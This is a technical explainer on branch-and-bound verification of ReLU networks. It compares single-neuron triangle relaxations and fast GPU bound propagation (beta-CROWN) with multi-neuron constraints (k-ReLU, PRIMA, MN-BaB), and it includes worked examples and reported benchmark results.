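# Multi-neuron relaxations in branch-and-bound verification of neural networks

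## The verification problem, splitting, and what a tighter bound costs

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some region. A common case is robustness. If a classifier labels a photograph correctly, it should give the same label to every image that differs from the photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. Testing can reveal a violation, but it can't prove that there are none, because the region holds too many images to try. A verifier works on the region as a whole. It is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can decide every property given enough time.

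Many of the strongest complete verifiers use branch-and-bound. They compute a bound on the network's output over the whole input region, and if the bound is too loose to settle the question, they split the problem into parts and bound each part. The number of parts can grow exponentially, so tighter bounds are useful. A multi-neuron relaxation, an approximation that constrains several neurons jointly, gives a tighter bound and so needs fewer splits. But each bound takes longer to compute, and verifier designers have made different choices between fewer splits and faster bounds.

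### The task

These networks alternate affine layers with layers of ReLUs. An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) takes one number h and outputs y = max(h, 0), so positive numbers pass through and negative ones become zero.

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, bring every question about such a network into one canonical form. They append the property to the network as extra layers, so that the whole has a single output f and the property holds exactly when f is positive throughout the input region. For robustness against one rival class, f is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. The region is usually a box, in which each input coordinate lies within a distance ε of its original value. The task is then to prove that

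min f(x) > 0, over all x in the box.

A verifier does not need to find this minimum exactly. Any lower bound above zero proves the property, and any input with f below zero is a counterexample that disproves it.

If the network had only affine layers, this would be a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear inequalities), which standard solvers handle efficiently. The ReLUs make the problem NP-hard. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that Reluplex, an early exact solver from 2017, could take several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of one example on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons.

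### Unstable neurons and the triangle

Suppose the verifier knows that h stays between l and u for every input in the box. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active and y = h. If u is at most 0, it is always inactive and y = 0. Both cases are linear, so neither needs an approximation. Only unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, need one.

The usual approximation is a convex relaxation: a convex region that contains the bent graph of the ReLU. Since the region contains every pair (h, y) that the real neuron can produce, a minimum over the region can be too low but never too high, and a bound that comes out positive is a valid proof. A single-neuron relaxation treats each ReLU alone. The tightest one is a triangle with the sides

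y ≥ 0, y ≥ h, and y ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper side is y ≤ (h + 1)/2, so at h = 0 the relaxed neuron can output anything up to 0.5, while the real one outputs 0. The area of the triangle is |l|·u/2, so halving both |l| and u reduces it to a quarter.

Relaxing an exact encoding of the network gives the same triangle. The exact encoding gives each unstable neuron a ReLU indicator z, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, and requires y ≥ 0, y ≥ h, y ≤ u·z and y ≤ h − l(1 − z). Setting z = 0 forces y = 0, and setting z = 1 forces y = h. This is a mixed-integer program, which is exact but slow to solve. Letting z take any value from 0 to 1 turns it into a linear program. As z grows, the limit u·z rises and the limit h − l(1 − z) falls, so y can be largest where they meet, at z = (h − l)/(u − l). There, both limits equal the upper side of the triangle.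 A verifier that keeps z as a variable can also add inequalities that involve it. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane, or cut, if it removes part of the relaxation but no real behaviour of the network.

### Computing a bound by propagation

Once every ReLU is relaxed, the verifier could pass the linear program to a solver, which *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes as the typical bounding step in branch-and-bound. These solvers scale poorly to large networks. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2022) notes that many recent verifiers instead use bound propagation, which consists mostly of matrix products and runs well on a GPU.

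Bound propagation starts at the output and works backwards. Suppose the verifier already has a lower bound on f that is linear in the outputs of some ReLU layer, f ≥ a1·y1 + … + an·yn + c. To move behind the ReLUs it replaces each y with a straight line in h:

- Where the coefficient of y is negative, a large y lowers f, so the safe substitute is the upper side of the triangle.
- Where the coefficient is positive, a small y lowers f, and the safe substitute is a line αh that runs below the ReLU, with any slope α between 0 and 1.
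- A stable neuron needs no approximation, since y is h or 0.

The result is linear in the h values. The verifier then substitutes the affine formula for each h, without loosening the bound, and gets a bound in terms of the previous layer. Once it reaches the input, it has a linear function over a box. It can minimize this function without a solver by setting each coordinate to whichever end of its interval lowers the sum. The minimum is therefore the function's value at the centre of the box minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

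Every slope α in the permitted range gives a sound bound, so the verifier can search for good slopes by gradient ascent. It can optimise dual variables in the same way. To use an extra constraint g ≤ 0, the verifier adds λ·g to the expression it minimises, with a multiplier λ ≥ 0. On inputs that satisfy the constraint, the added term is zero or negative, so the bound stays sound for every λ, and a good λ raises it. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) enforces both split decisions and multi-neuron constraints this way.

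A verifier needs l and u for every neuron before it can construct the triangles. It can get them from interval arithmetic, which is fast but crude, or by treating each neuron in turn as the output and propagating bounds from there. Much of the computation for a tight bound goes into these intermediate values. Bunel and colleagues found that recomputing them after each split gives smaller triangles but can take a lot of computation. On some problems, updating only some of the layers was enough.

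### The branch-and-bound loop

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) and the longer treatment by Bunel and colleagues cast network verification as branch-and-bound and showed that earlier exact solvers, including Reluplex, are special cases of it. The algorithm keeps a list of open subproblems, starting with the original problem at the root of the search tree. Each subproblem is the original problem plus the splits that led to it.

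1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on f.
2. If the bound is positive, the property holds on this part. Drop it.
3. Otherwise evaluate the real network at a promising input, such as the one where the linear bound is lowest. If f is negative there, stop: the property is false.
4. If neither happens, split the subproblem in two and put both parts on the list.

An empty list means that the verifier has proved the property.

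Step 4 does not specify what to split. Neuron splitting picks an unstable ReLU and divides the problem into the case h ≤ 0, where y = 0, and the case h ≥ 0, where y = h. Neither case needs the triangle relaxation for that neuron. Input splitting cuts the input box into smaller boxes, usually across one coordinate, which tightens l and u at every layer. Bunel and colleagues note that input splits are simple and never produce a subproblem with contradictory constraints, as a set of neuron splits can. In their experiments, input splits did well on small networks with few inputs. With many inputs, some of the better heuristics for choosing a cut require a lot of computation, and in a large convolutional network the input coordinates are a small share of the possible splits. Bunel and colleagues therefore designed a fast heuristic for choosing neurons, and Ferrari and colleagues, who work on image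 classifiers, split only neurons.

Neuron splitting makes the method complete, regardless of how tight the relaxation is. Once a branch has split every unstable neuron, each ReLU is either y = h or y = 0, so f is a composition of affine maps and is therefore affine on that part of the box. The split decisions are themselves linear inequalities, so minimizing f there is a linear program, which a solver can solve exactly. With n unstable neurons there are at most 2^n such leaves. Together they cover the box, so the property holds if and only if the minimum is positive on every leaf.

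Completeness depends on enforcing the split constraints. Suppose a neuron has input h between −2 and 2 and output y, and we look at the part where h ≥ 0. A verifier that sets y = h but omits the inequality will report a minimum of −2 for y, when the true minimum is 0. Adding the constraint with a multiplier of 1 raises this bound to 0. Ferrari and colleagues therefore state completeness for a verifier that finds optimal multipliers for the splits. The argument also requires piecewise-linear activations, because no number of splits makes a sigmoid linear.

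In practice, no verifier can check 2^n leaves on a network of any interest. Verification is therefore practical only if the bound closes branches early, in step 2.

### Two neurons, worked in full

Let x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1]. The hidden layer computes h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, and y1 and y2 are the ReLUs of h1 and h2. The property to prove is that f = 2.5 − y1 − y2 is positive on the whole box.

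This example is easy to solve by hand. The sum y1 + y2 equals the largest of 0, h1, h2 and h1 + h2, which are 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1. None of these exceeds 2 on the box, and 2·x1 reaches 2 when x1 = 1. The true minimum of f is therefore 0.5, so the property holds.

A verifier with single-neuron bounds has to work harder. Both h1 and h2 range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable, and the upper sides of their triangles are y1 ≤ 1 + h1/2 and y2 ≤ 1 + h2/2. Both outputs enter f with a negative sign, so bound propagation substitutes these upper sides:

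f ≥ 2.5 − (1 + h1/2) − (1 + h2/2) = 0.5 − (h1 + h2)/2 = 0.5 − x1 ≥ −0.5.

A linear-programming solver would do no better with the same triangles. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, they allow y1 = y2 = 1.5, which gives a relaxed f of −0.5. The real network has y1 = y2 = 1 and f = 0.5 at that point, so it is not a counterexample. The verifier must split, and it starts with the first neuron.

| Subproblem | Substitution | Lower bound on f | Result |
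|---|---|---|---|
| Root | y1 ≤ 1 + h1/2, y2 ≤ 1 + h2/2 | −0.5 | Split on h1 |
| h1 ≤ 0 | y1 = 0, y2 ≤ 1 + h2/2 | 0.5 | Proved |
| h1 ≥ 0 | y1 = h1, y2 ≤ 1 + h2/2 | −0.5 | Split on h2 |
| h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≤ 0 | y1 = h1, y2 = 0 | 0.5 | Proved |
| h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ 0 | y1 = h1, y2 = h2 | 0.5 | Proved |

The third row shows how a split can fail to help. With y1 = h1 exact, the bound becomes 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, and its minimum is still −0.5, now at x1 = x2 = 1. There h2 = 0, and the one remaining triangle lets y2 be 1 when it should be 0. In the last row y1 + y2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. The proof takes five bound computations in all, and by symmetry it would take five if the verifier began with h2. (Halving the input box repeatedly also settles the example in the end.)

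Now add one inequality to the root, a multi-neuron constraint that ties both neurons together:

y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + (h1 + h2)/2.

The right-hand side equals 1 + x1, so f ≥ 1.5 − x1 ≥ 0.5. One bound computation proves the property, and the bound is exact.

The constraint is valid because any ReLU satisfies 2y − h = |h|. Multiplied by 2 and rearranged, the inequality becomes |h1| + |h2| ≤ 2 for the real network, which is true on the box because |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| is twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|. The upper sides of the two triangles, rewritten in the same way, give only |h1| ≤ 2 and |h2| ≤ 2. These bounds allow both neurons to be at their extremes together, which no input can achieve because h1 = ±2 forces h2 = 0.

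The hidden layer comes from *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019), which bounds a different output, y1 + 2·y2. Its triangle relaxations give an upper bound of 5. The joint constraint lowers this to 4, the true maximum.

### The limit of single neurons, and where joint constraints come from

Salman and colleagues proved that a large family of fast verifiers, including many derived through quite different mathematics, cannot produce a tighter bound than the best relaxation of each nonlinearity taken alone. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. For a ReLU, the best such relaxation is the triangle, so a better choice of lines would not have prevented the failure in the example.

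To see how much it matters, Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years solving the triangle relaxation to optimality on image classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The results were only slightly better than those of an existing method that needs less computation. The smallest harmful perturbation an attack could find was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the radius the relaxation could guarantee. Some of that gap may exist because the attack missed smaller perturbations, but the optimal relaxation also did little to narrow the gap to exact answers where they had them. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, report a result from earlier work by Baader and colleagues that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds even for the maximum of two numbers, whichever ReLU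 network computes it.

Splitting, which removes triangles altogether, is one way past the barrier, and a tighter relaxation is another. The tightest convex relaxation is the convex hull of the whole network's behaviour, the smallest convex set that contains every combination of values the network can produce, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes that computing it is no easier than the original problem. Even the hull of one layer is impractical to compute, because the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Multi-neuron constraints are a compromise that uses the hulls of small groups of neurons.

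The k-ReLU method of Singh and colleagues builds them by first dividing the unstable neurons of a layer into groups of k. For each group, it bounds every sum of the h values with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, not all zero, which gives 3^k − 1 inequalities. The two neurons in the example have eight. Four give the ranges of h1 and h2, and the other four are together equivalent to |h1| + |h2| ≤ 2. The method then divides the region defined by these inequalities into 2^k cases, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons, writes down the exact linear behaviour in each case, and takes the convex hull of all the cases. The faces of the hull are the constraints. In the example, they are the lower sides of both triangles and the joint inequality, which makes the upper sides redundant.

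Singh and colleagues proved that the result is strictly tighter than the triangles whenever the region for some group is strictly smaller than the box of separate ranges. For a digit classifier with 9 layers of 200 neurons, they also computed a box guaranteed to contain the network's outputs. Its volume fell from about 4.5·10^14 with triangles to 5.1·10^7 with pairs and 3.0·10^5 with triples. The box has ten dimensions, one for each digit, so its typical side shrank about fivefold with pairs and eightfold with triples.

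k-ReLU can handle only small groups of neurons, and few of them, because each exact hull has 2k dimensions and combines 2^k pieces. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021), a later framework from the same research team, approximates the hulls instead, using overlapping groups of typically three to five neurons. It splits each group's input region into active and inactive cases, then adds the output variables one at a time and merges the pieces as it goes, so most of the computation happens in fewer dimensions. The merging step takes polynomial time and is exact in up to three dimensions. In higher dimensions it may enlarge the hull but never cuts off part of it. Müller et al. report that PRIMA can process up to two orders of magnitude more groups than before. Their illustration uses nearly the same region as the example, with one corner cut off by h2 ≤ 1.2, and yields the same joint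 inequality.

### When tightness pays

The two proofs of the example can now be priced. Let c_loose be the average cost of bounding one subproblem with triangles alone and N_loose the number of subproblems that the search then needs. Let c_tight and N_tight be the same quantities with the tighter relaxation, and S the cost of setting it up, which for k-ReLU or PRIMA means finding the groups and computing their hulls. The tighter relaxation is the faster choice when

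S + N_tight·c_tight < N_loose·c_loose.

In the example, N_tight = 1 and N_loose = 5, so the condition is S + c_tight < 5·c_loose. The joint constraint reduces total computation if finding it and computing the bound with it take less computation than five ordinary bounds.

Whether the joint constraint is worth using depends on the problem, as replacing the constant 2.5 with a variable t shows. For f = t − y1 − y2, the triangles give a lower bound of t − 3 at the root, and the joint constraint gives t − 2, which is the true minimum. If t is above 3, the triangles already prove the property at the root, so N_loose is 1 and the joint constraint adds computation without saving any splits. If t is below 2, the property is false, and evaluating the network at x1 = 1 finds a counterexample at the root under either method. The tighter bound saves splits only when t is between 2 and 3. At a given subproblem,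 a better bound saves work when it raises the bound from below zero to above zero. An improvement from −0.5 to −0.1 takes more computation and the verifier still has to make the same split, though the improvement may help further down the tree.

Tighter bounds slow verification much more on real networks than on a toy one. Ferrari and colleagues ran their verifier MN-BaB on 100 CIFAR-10 images with branching switched off, once with PRIMA's constraints and once without. They measured verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust within the time limit. On ResNet6-A, a network with weak regularisation, the constraints raised verified accuracy from 30% to 39% and the average time from 0.4 to 13.2 seconds, a factor of 33. On ResNet6-B, which has the same architecture but stronger regularisation, verified accuracy rose from 58%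 to 61% and the average time from 0.7 to 4.1 seconds, a factor of about 6. By the break-even condition, when the constraints prove a property of ResNet6-A at the root, they save time only if the loose search would have needed more than about 33 subproblems. This figure is rough because the times are averages over easy and hard images and combine S with c_tight, although a search that goes on to branch need not spend all of S again at every subproblem.

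Thirty-three subproblems are not many for a binary tree, since a full tree of depth d has 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes, or 63 at depth five. ETH SRI, the research group behind MN-BaB, uses this growth to argue for the constraints: a bound that closes branches at a smaller depth saves exponentially many subproblems, while only multiplying the computation for each one. If every branch closes one level earlier, the tree shrinks by about half, so a bound that takes 33 times the computation per subproblem must close branches about five levels earlier to break even. The condition cannot be used to predict how many levels a given relaxation will save, because N_loose and N_tight are known only after the searches have run.

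## The case for cheap bounds and many splits

A tighter relaxation saves time only when the search with the looser one takes a lot of total work, N_loose·c_loose. Some verifier designers keep the triangle relaxation and try to reduce that work instead. They lower c_loose, the work per subproblem, by bounding thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU, and they lower N_loose, the number of subproblems, by choosing better neurons to split.

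The argument for many splits is that each split makes a neuron exactly linear in both halves, so its relaxation error disappears from those subproblems and every subproblem below them. A multi-neuron constraint usually removes only part of the error, and the verifier has to include the constraint in every later bound computation. The convex relaxation barrier also limits only the bound on a single subproblem, not the minimum over a whole tree of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make this case for their own method in *Beta-CROWN*. Each of their subproblems is still subject to the barrier, but their verifier works through so many that it often outperforms methods that break the barrier.

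### How β-CROWN uses a split

CROWN is a bound propagation method of the kind described above, and it cannot enforce a split constraint. After a split on h ≥ 0, it can set y = h, but it still minimises over the whole box. β-CROWN adds the split constraints to the backward pass, using one dual variable β for each split neuron.

1. At each ReLU layer, replace the outputs of unsplit neurons as in ordinary bound propagation. A neuron split to h ≥ 0 gets y = h, and a neuron split to h ≤ 0 gets y = 0.
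2. Before moving on to the previous layer, add −βh for each neuron split to h ≥ 0, and +βh for each neuron split to h ≤ 0.
3. At the input, minimise over the box as usual. Compute how this minimum changes with each β and each slope α, move them all a small step in the direction that raises it, and start again. Set any β that has become negative to zero, and move any α that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer end.

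Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound because the added term is zero or negative wherever the split holds. If every β is zero, the method reduces to CROWN. The verifier can therefore stop the ascent at any point and still have a sound bound. Wang and colleagues took 20 steps.

The two-neuron example shows the effect if we flip the sign of y1, so that f = 2.5 + y1 − y2. The upper side of the second triangle gives f ≥ 1.5 + y1 − h2/2. At the root the verifier replaces y1 by α·h1, and the bound is

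1.5 − |α − 0.5| − |α + 0.5|.

A verifier that fixes α at 1 gets −0.5 and has to split on h1. The half with h1 ≤ 0 is easy, since y1 = 0 gives a bound of 0.5. In the other half y1 = h1, and the bound becomes 1.5 + 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2, with a minimum of −0.5 at x1 = x2 = −1. But h1 is −2 there, so that input does not belong to this half at all. Subtracting β·h1 changes the minimum to

1.5 − |0.5 − β| − |1.5 − β|.

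This bound is −0.5 at β = 0 and rises by 2 per unit of β until it reaches the true minimum of 0.5 at β = 0.5. Any β between 0.25 and 1.75 proves the subproblem, so gradient ascent does not have to find the best value. Gradient ascent on α could also have avoided the split, because any α below 0.75 proves the property at the root.

No solver is necessary because the ascent solves the same problem in its dual form. Every linear program has a dual, a maximisation over multipliers, which has the same optimal value whenever the program has a solution. Wang and colleagues proved that the minimum in step 3 is the dual objective of the triangle program with the split constraints included. With the best α and β, and the same ranges l and u for every neuron, β-CROWN therefore gives the same bound as the solver. If no input satisfies all the splits, the dual bound can rise without limit, and the verifier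 can discard the subproblem. *Fast and Complete*, which ran CROWN on a GPU without the split constraints, needed a linear-programming solver to detect these cases.

β-CROWN can even beat the solver's bound, because it can tune l and u with further sets of α and β. In the branch-and-bound experiments, though, Wang and colleagues found it too expensive to do this in every subproblem. They computed the ranges once at the root and afterwards updated only those of the split neurons. The bounds were looser, but the search covered so many more subproblems that most networks gained overall.

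### What the speed bought

In 2021, Wang and colleagues reported that β-CROWN was up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch-and-bound with a linear-programming solver on small CIFAR-10 networks. The solver-based verifiers ran on CPUs, so some of the speed-up comes from the hardware, although β-CROWN also did well on a single CPU core. The tool built on it, α,β-CROWN, won that year's VNN-COMP, an international competition for neural network verifiers.

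The comparison between β-CROWN and PRIMA is more relevant to multi-neuron relaxations. On a small convolutional MNIST network, PRIMA proved 59.8% of 1,000 images robust, at an average of 42 seconds each. β-CROWN with splitting proved 72.7% at 7 seconds, and adversarial attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 73.2%. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, PRIMA proved 48.3% at 176 seconds and β-CROWN proved 51.6% at 15 seconds, with an upper limit of 55.0%. The times are not strictly comparable, since most of the PRIMA results come from its own paper. The results show that many splits with fast bounds can prove more images robust than one slow bound. Because PRIMA did no splitting, the comparison can't show whether PRIMA's multi-neuron constraints would have helped inside the search tree.

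Wang and colleagues also discuss an earlier GPU verifier that branched with a relaxation tighter than the triangle. They write that, in most settings, the benefits of this relaxation are offset by the extra computation and the difficulty of implementing it efficiently.

### Choosing the neuron

The order of splits can greatly change the size of the tree. The ideal rule would split every candidate neuron, bound both halves and keep the best split, but this is too slow when a network may have thousands of unstable neurons. BaBSR, the heuristic of Bunel and colleagues, estimates how much splitting each neuron would raise the bound and splits the neuron with the highest estimate. It is fast because it does not propagate the changed bound all the way to the input. According to Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, it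 stops at the layer before the split neuron and ignores the remaining coefficients. Their own heuristic stores linear bounds from the first verification pass and uses them to propagate the changed bound directly to the input.

Filtered smart branching (FSB), from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, uses BaBSR only to draw up a shortlist. For each neuron on the list it makes a trial split, computes real bounds by propagation, and picks the neuron with the largest improvement. Each decision takes more computation and memory, but the choice is better. Replacing BaBSR with FSB roughly halved β-CROWN's average time on one of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. (Ferrari and colleagues later designed two rules, ACS and cost-adjusted branching, for a verifier with multi-neuron constraints.)

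FSB looks one split ahead. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) look two splits ahead, but only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice duplicates the most work. Their scores favour balanced splits. In one version, a split that fixes a further neurons in one half and b in the other scores ab/(a + b + 1), so five and five score about 2.3, while nine and one score about 0.8. The trial splits can also yield facts about the parent subproblem, since a neuron that is active in both halves must be active in the whole. They used such facts in Marabou, a CPU-based verifier, but not in α,β-CROWN, where tighter neuron ranges can change the slopes and loosen the bound. They report solving up to 57% more instances across the two verifiers.

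### Letting the failed bound choose

When a bound fails to prove the property, the verifier can test the real network at the input x* where the linear bound is lowest. If the property holds there, x* is a spurious counterexample caused by the loose relaxation. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, next split the neuron whose relaxation contributes most to the looseness at x*.

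The neuron with the widest input range does not always have the largest relaxation error. In one illustration, one neuron has inputs from −2 to 18 and another from −4 to 4. At x*, the first neuron's input is h = 8, and the upper side of its triangle is 1 above the true output. The second neuron's input is h = 0, and its upper side is 2 above the true output, so splitting the narrower neuron removes the larger error.

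The score multiplies this gap by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the linear bound. Gradient ascent on α can already improve the lower line but can't move the upper side of the triangle, so the score counts only neurons with a negative coefficient, where the bound relies on the upper side. Computing the score requires no trial splits, and bound propagation already produces both x* and the coefficients.

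Li and colleagues built the rule into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and FSB. The table gives the mean number of branches and the mean time per instance.

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699; 9.8 s | 8; 7.1 s | 6; 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533; 25.2 s | 52,884; 30.9 s | 19,768; 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474; 40.7 s | 48,757; 29.4 s | 34,936; 26.1 s |
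| MNIST ConvBig | 911; 8.5 s | 996; 9.6 s | 651; 8.4 s |

These results are weaker than the paper's claim of significantly smaller trees. The new rule needed more branches than BaBSR on two of the four networks, and FSB needed the fewest on all four. FSB was also faster on average on every network except Deep. The new rule compares better on median time, with 3.0 seconds on the Wide network against 4.4 for BaBSR and 3.4 for FSB. It seems to do well on typical instances and badly on a few hard ones, which dominate the mean.

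The ablations suggest that the gain comes much more from leaving out the lower-side errors than from using the counterexample. Leaving out those errors cut the average from 43,855 branches to 578 on Base instances that both versions solved. When Li and colleagues measured the gap at the centre of the domain instead of at x*, the mean rose only from 8 to 11 branches on the Deep network, though it rose by half on the Wide one.

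### Searching in a better order

A verifier can also change which subproblem it opens next. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a method that first opens the subproblems most likely to contain a real counterexample. Oliva ranks subproblems by their depth and by how far their bounds lie below zero. It uses depth because a subproblem with more splits has less relaxation left, so its negative bound is more likely to reflect a real violation. In the paper's small example, two open subproblems have bounds of −2 and −1.8. Oliva expands the first and finds a counterexample beneath it, which saves two bound computations.

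Oliva's greedy version always takes the top-ranked subproblem. A second version, based on simulated annealing, often accepts unpromising subproblems at first, in case the ranking is misleading, and accepts fewer of them as the search goes on. On 690 problems over five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing approaches on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10.

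Oliva's gains came mainly on properties that turned out to be false. This is expected, because a proof has to close every branch, and changing the order of the branches does not tighten their bounds. The Oliva paper assumes that verifiers ordinarily visit branches first come, first served. BaBSR, as De Palma and colleagues describe it, already opens the subproblem with the lowest bound first, so a verifier that works this way probably has less to gain. For true properties, Oliva does not change the tradeoff between splits and tightness.

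### When very many neurons are unstable

The main objection to relying on splits is that each one removes the error of only one neuron. If the bound is loose because of small errors in thousands of neurons, one split barely tightens it, and the verifier has to repeat the remaining splits in both halves. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the result as a search tree that grows exponentially, which verifiers try to limit by tightening bounds after each split.

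Suppose a network consists of m separate copies of the original two-neuron example, each with its own two inputs, and f is 2m + 0.5 minus the sum of all the ReLU outputs. The true minimum is 0.5. The triangles add an error of 1 per copy, so the root bound is 0.5 − m, and a subproblem's bound is positive only when splits have removed the error from all m copies. One copy needs three leaves, as in the table of the first section, so m copies need at least 3^m leaves and 2·3^m − 1 subproblems, whichever neurons the verifier splits. That is at least 118,097 subproblems for 10 copies, or 20 neurons, and about 7 billion for 20 copies. In either case, one joint constraint per copy proves the property at the root.

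A GPU verifier can handle the smaller tree. Li and colleagues' runs on the Wide network averaged 52,884 branches in 31 seconds. At that rate, the larger tree would take about 47 days. Batching also helps less as networks grow, because each subproblem uses more memory. On one 24 GB GPU, Wang and colleagues bounded up to 4,096 subproblems at a time for small networks, but only 8 for a CIFAR-10 residual network.

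Defenders of fast bounds can reply that real networks are rarely this unfavourable. The copies do not interact, whereas a split in a real network can also narrow the ranges of neurons in later layers if the verifier recomputes those ranges. A verifier also needs to remove only enough error to bring the bound above zero. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the median search took at most 52 branches on every network, even with BaBSR. Tighter relaxations don't avoid the problem either, because more unstable neurons mean more groups to constrain and more work to compute each bound.

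This reply is convincing for typical instances but weaker for hard ones, where the mean is tens of thousands of branches and some searches time out. Better branching sometimes shortens these searches dramatically, as on the Deep network, where FSB cut the mean from 1,699 branches to 6. On the Base network, FSB saved a little under half the branches, about what a verifier would save by closing every branch one level earlier. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that all branch-and-bound verifiers, including theirs, are limited to networks far smaller than those used for ImageNet, a standard collection of full-size photographs.

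## The case for multi-neuron constraints in every subproblem

β-CROWN outperformed PRIMA with the help of splits, which PRIMA did not use, so the result could not show what PRIMA's constraints would do inside a search tree. In 2022, Ferrari and colleagues put them there. Their verifier, MN-BaB, computes bounds on a GPU much as β-CROWN does, but it also enforces multi-neuron constraints in every subproblem.

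Proponents of multi-neuron constraints argue that quickly computed bounds become less effective on larger networks and on networks not regularised for easy verification, because these have many unstable neurons. A multi-neuron constraint that holds on the whole input box also holds on every part of it, so the verifier can reuse it in every subproblem.

### Adding the constraints to the backward pass

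MN-BaB writes the multi-neuron constraints of a ReLU layer as one system of inequalities,

P·y + P̂·h ≤ p,

where h is the vector of the layer's inputs and y the vector of its outputs. Each row is one constraint. The groups that Müller and colleagues use in PRIMA are small, so almost every entry in a row is zero. In the two-neuron example the joint constraint was y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + (h1 + h2)/2. Its row has 1 and 1 in P, −1/2 and −1/2 in P̂, and 1 in p.

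Each constraint has its own dual variable γ ≥ 0. When the backward pass reaches the outputs of a ReLU layer with the bound f ≥ a·y + c, MN-BaB takes three steps.

1. It adds γ·(P·y + P̂·h − p), which is zero or negative for the real network. The coefficients of y change from a to a + γ·P.
2. It replaces each y with a line in h, as β-CROWN does, but chooses the line by the sign of the new coefficient.
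3. It adds β-CROWN's β terms for the split neurons.

The order matters. The multi-neuron constraints contain y, so they have to enter before step 2 eliminates it, and they can change the sign of a coefficient and with it the correct line. The split constraints contain only h and can wait. After all three steps, the coefficients of h are

(a + γ·P)·D + γ·P̂ + β·S,

where D is a diagonal matrix with the slopes from step 2, and S is a diagonal matrix with −1 for a neuron split to active, 1 for a neuron split to inactive and 0 for the rest. The verifier then substitutes the affine formula for h and continues with the previous layer.

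In the two-neuron example, f = 2.5 − y1 − y2, so both coefficients start at −1, and step 1 changes them to γ − 1. For γ between 0 and 1 they are negative or zero, and step 2 uses the upper sides y1 ≤ 1 + h1/2 and y2 ≤ 1 + h2/2. Since (h1 + h2)/2 = x1, the result is

f ≥ 2.5 − (1 − γ)(2 + x1) − γ(1 + x1) = 0.5 + γ − x1.

The minimum over the box is γ − 0.5, at x1 = 1. Setting γ = 0 gives the old triangle bound of −0.5. Any γ above 0.5 proves the property, and γ = 1 gives the true minimum of 0.5.

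When γ exceeds 1, both coefficients are positive and the verifier switches to the lower lines αh. If both slopes are 1, the bound stays at 0.5 until γ reaches 2 and then falls. If both slopes are 0, the bound starts falling at γ = 1, by 2 per unit of γ. The best slopes therefore depend on the multipliers, and MN-BaB adjusts α, β and γ together by gradient ascent.

With γ = 0 throughout, the procedure is the same as β-CROWN's. Given the same ranges l and u and the best multipliers, the constraints therefore cannot loosen the bound. They increase computation, because each one adds a variable to tune and a term to every backward pass.

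MN-BaB also uses the constraints to compute the ranges l and u, which can shrink the triangles in later layers. Ideally, every neuron would have two sets of slopes and multipliers, one for each end of its range. To save memory, all neurons in a layer share one set for their lower ends and another for their upper ends. Sharing keeps the ranges sound but can make them wider.

### What happens after a split

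After a split, MN-BaB recomputes ranges only in the layers after the split neuron. The ranges of earlier neurons and of other neurons in the same layer would not change, because a backward pass that starts at one of them never reaches the new constraint. This is still more work than β-CROWN did in its experiments, where it updated only the ranges of the split neurons.

Ferrari and colleagues do not state whether they also recompute the multi-neuron constraints. Their formula for the computation a split requires has no term for recomputing them, which suggests that MN-BaB computes the constraints once and reuses them throughout the tree.

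Reusing the joint constraints would be sound, but they could become less useful deeper in the branch-and-bound tree. Suppose x1 and x2 in the two-neuron example are outputs of an earlier layer, and splits in that layer narrow both to [−0.5, 0.5]. Then h1 and h2 range over [−1, 1], and the upper sides of the recomputed triangles are y1 ≤ 0.5 + h1/2 and y2 ≤ 0.5 + h2/2. Adding these gives the old joint constraint, which is therefore redundant. Recomputing the joint constraint would give y1 + y2 ≤ 0.5 + (h1 + h2)/2, which is tighter by 0.5.

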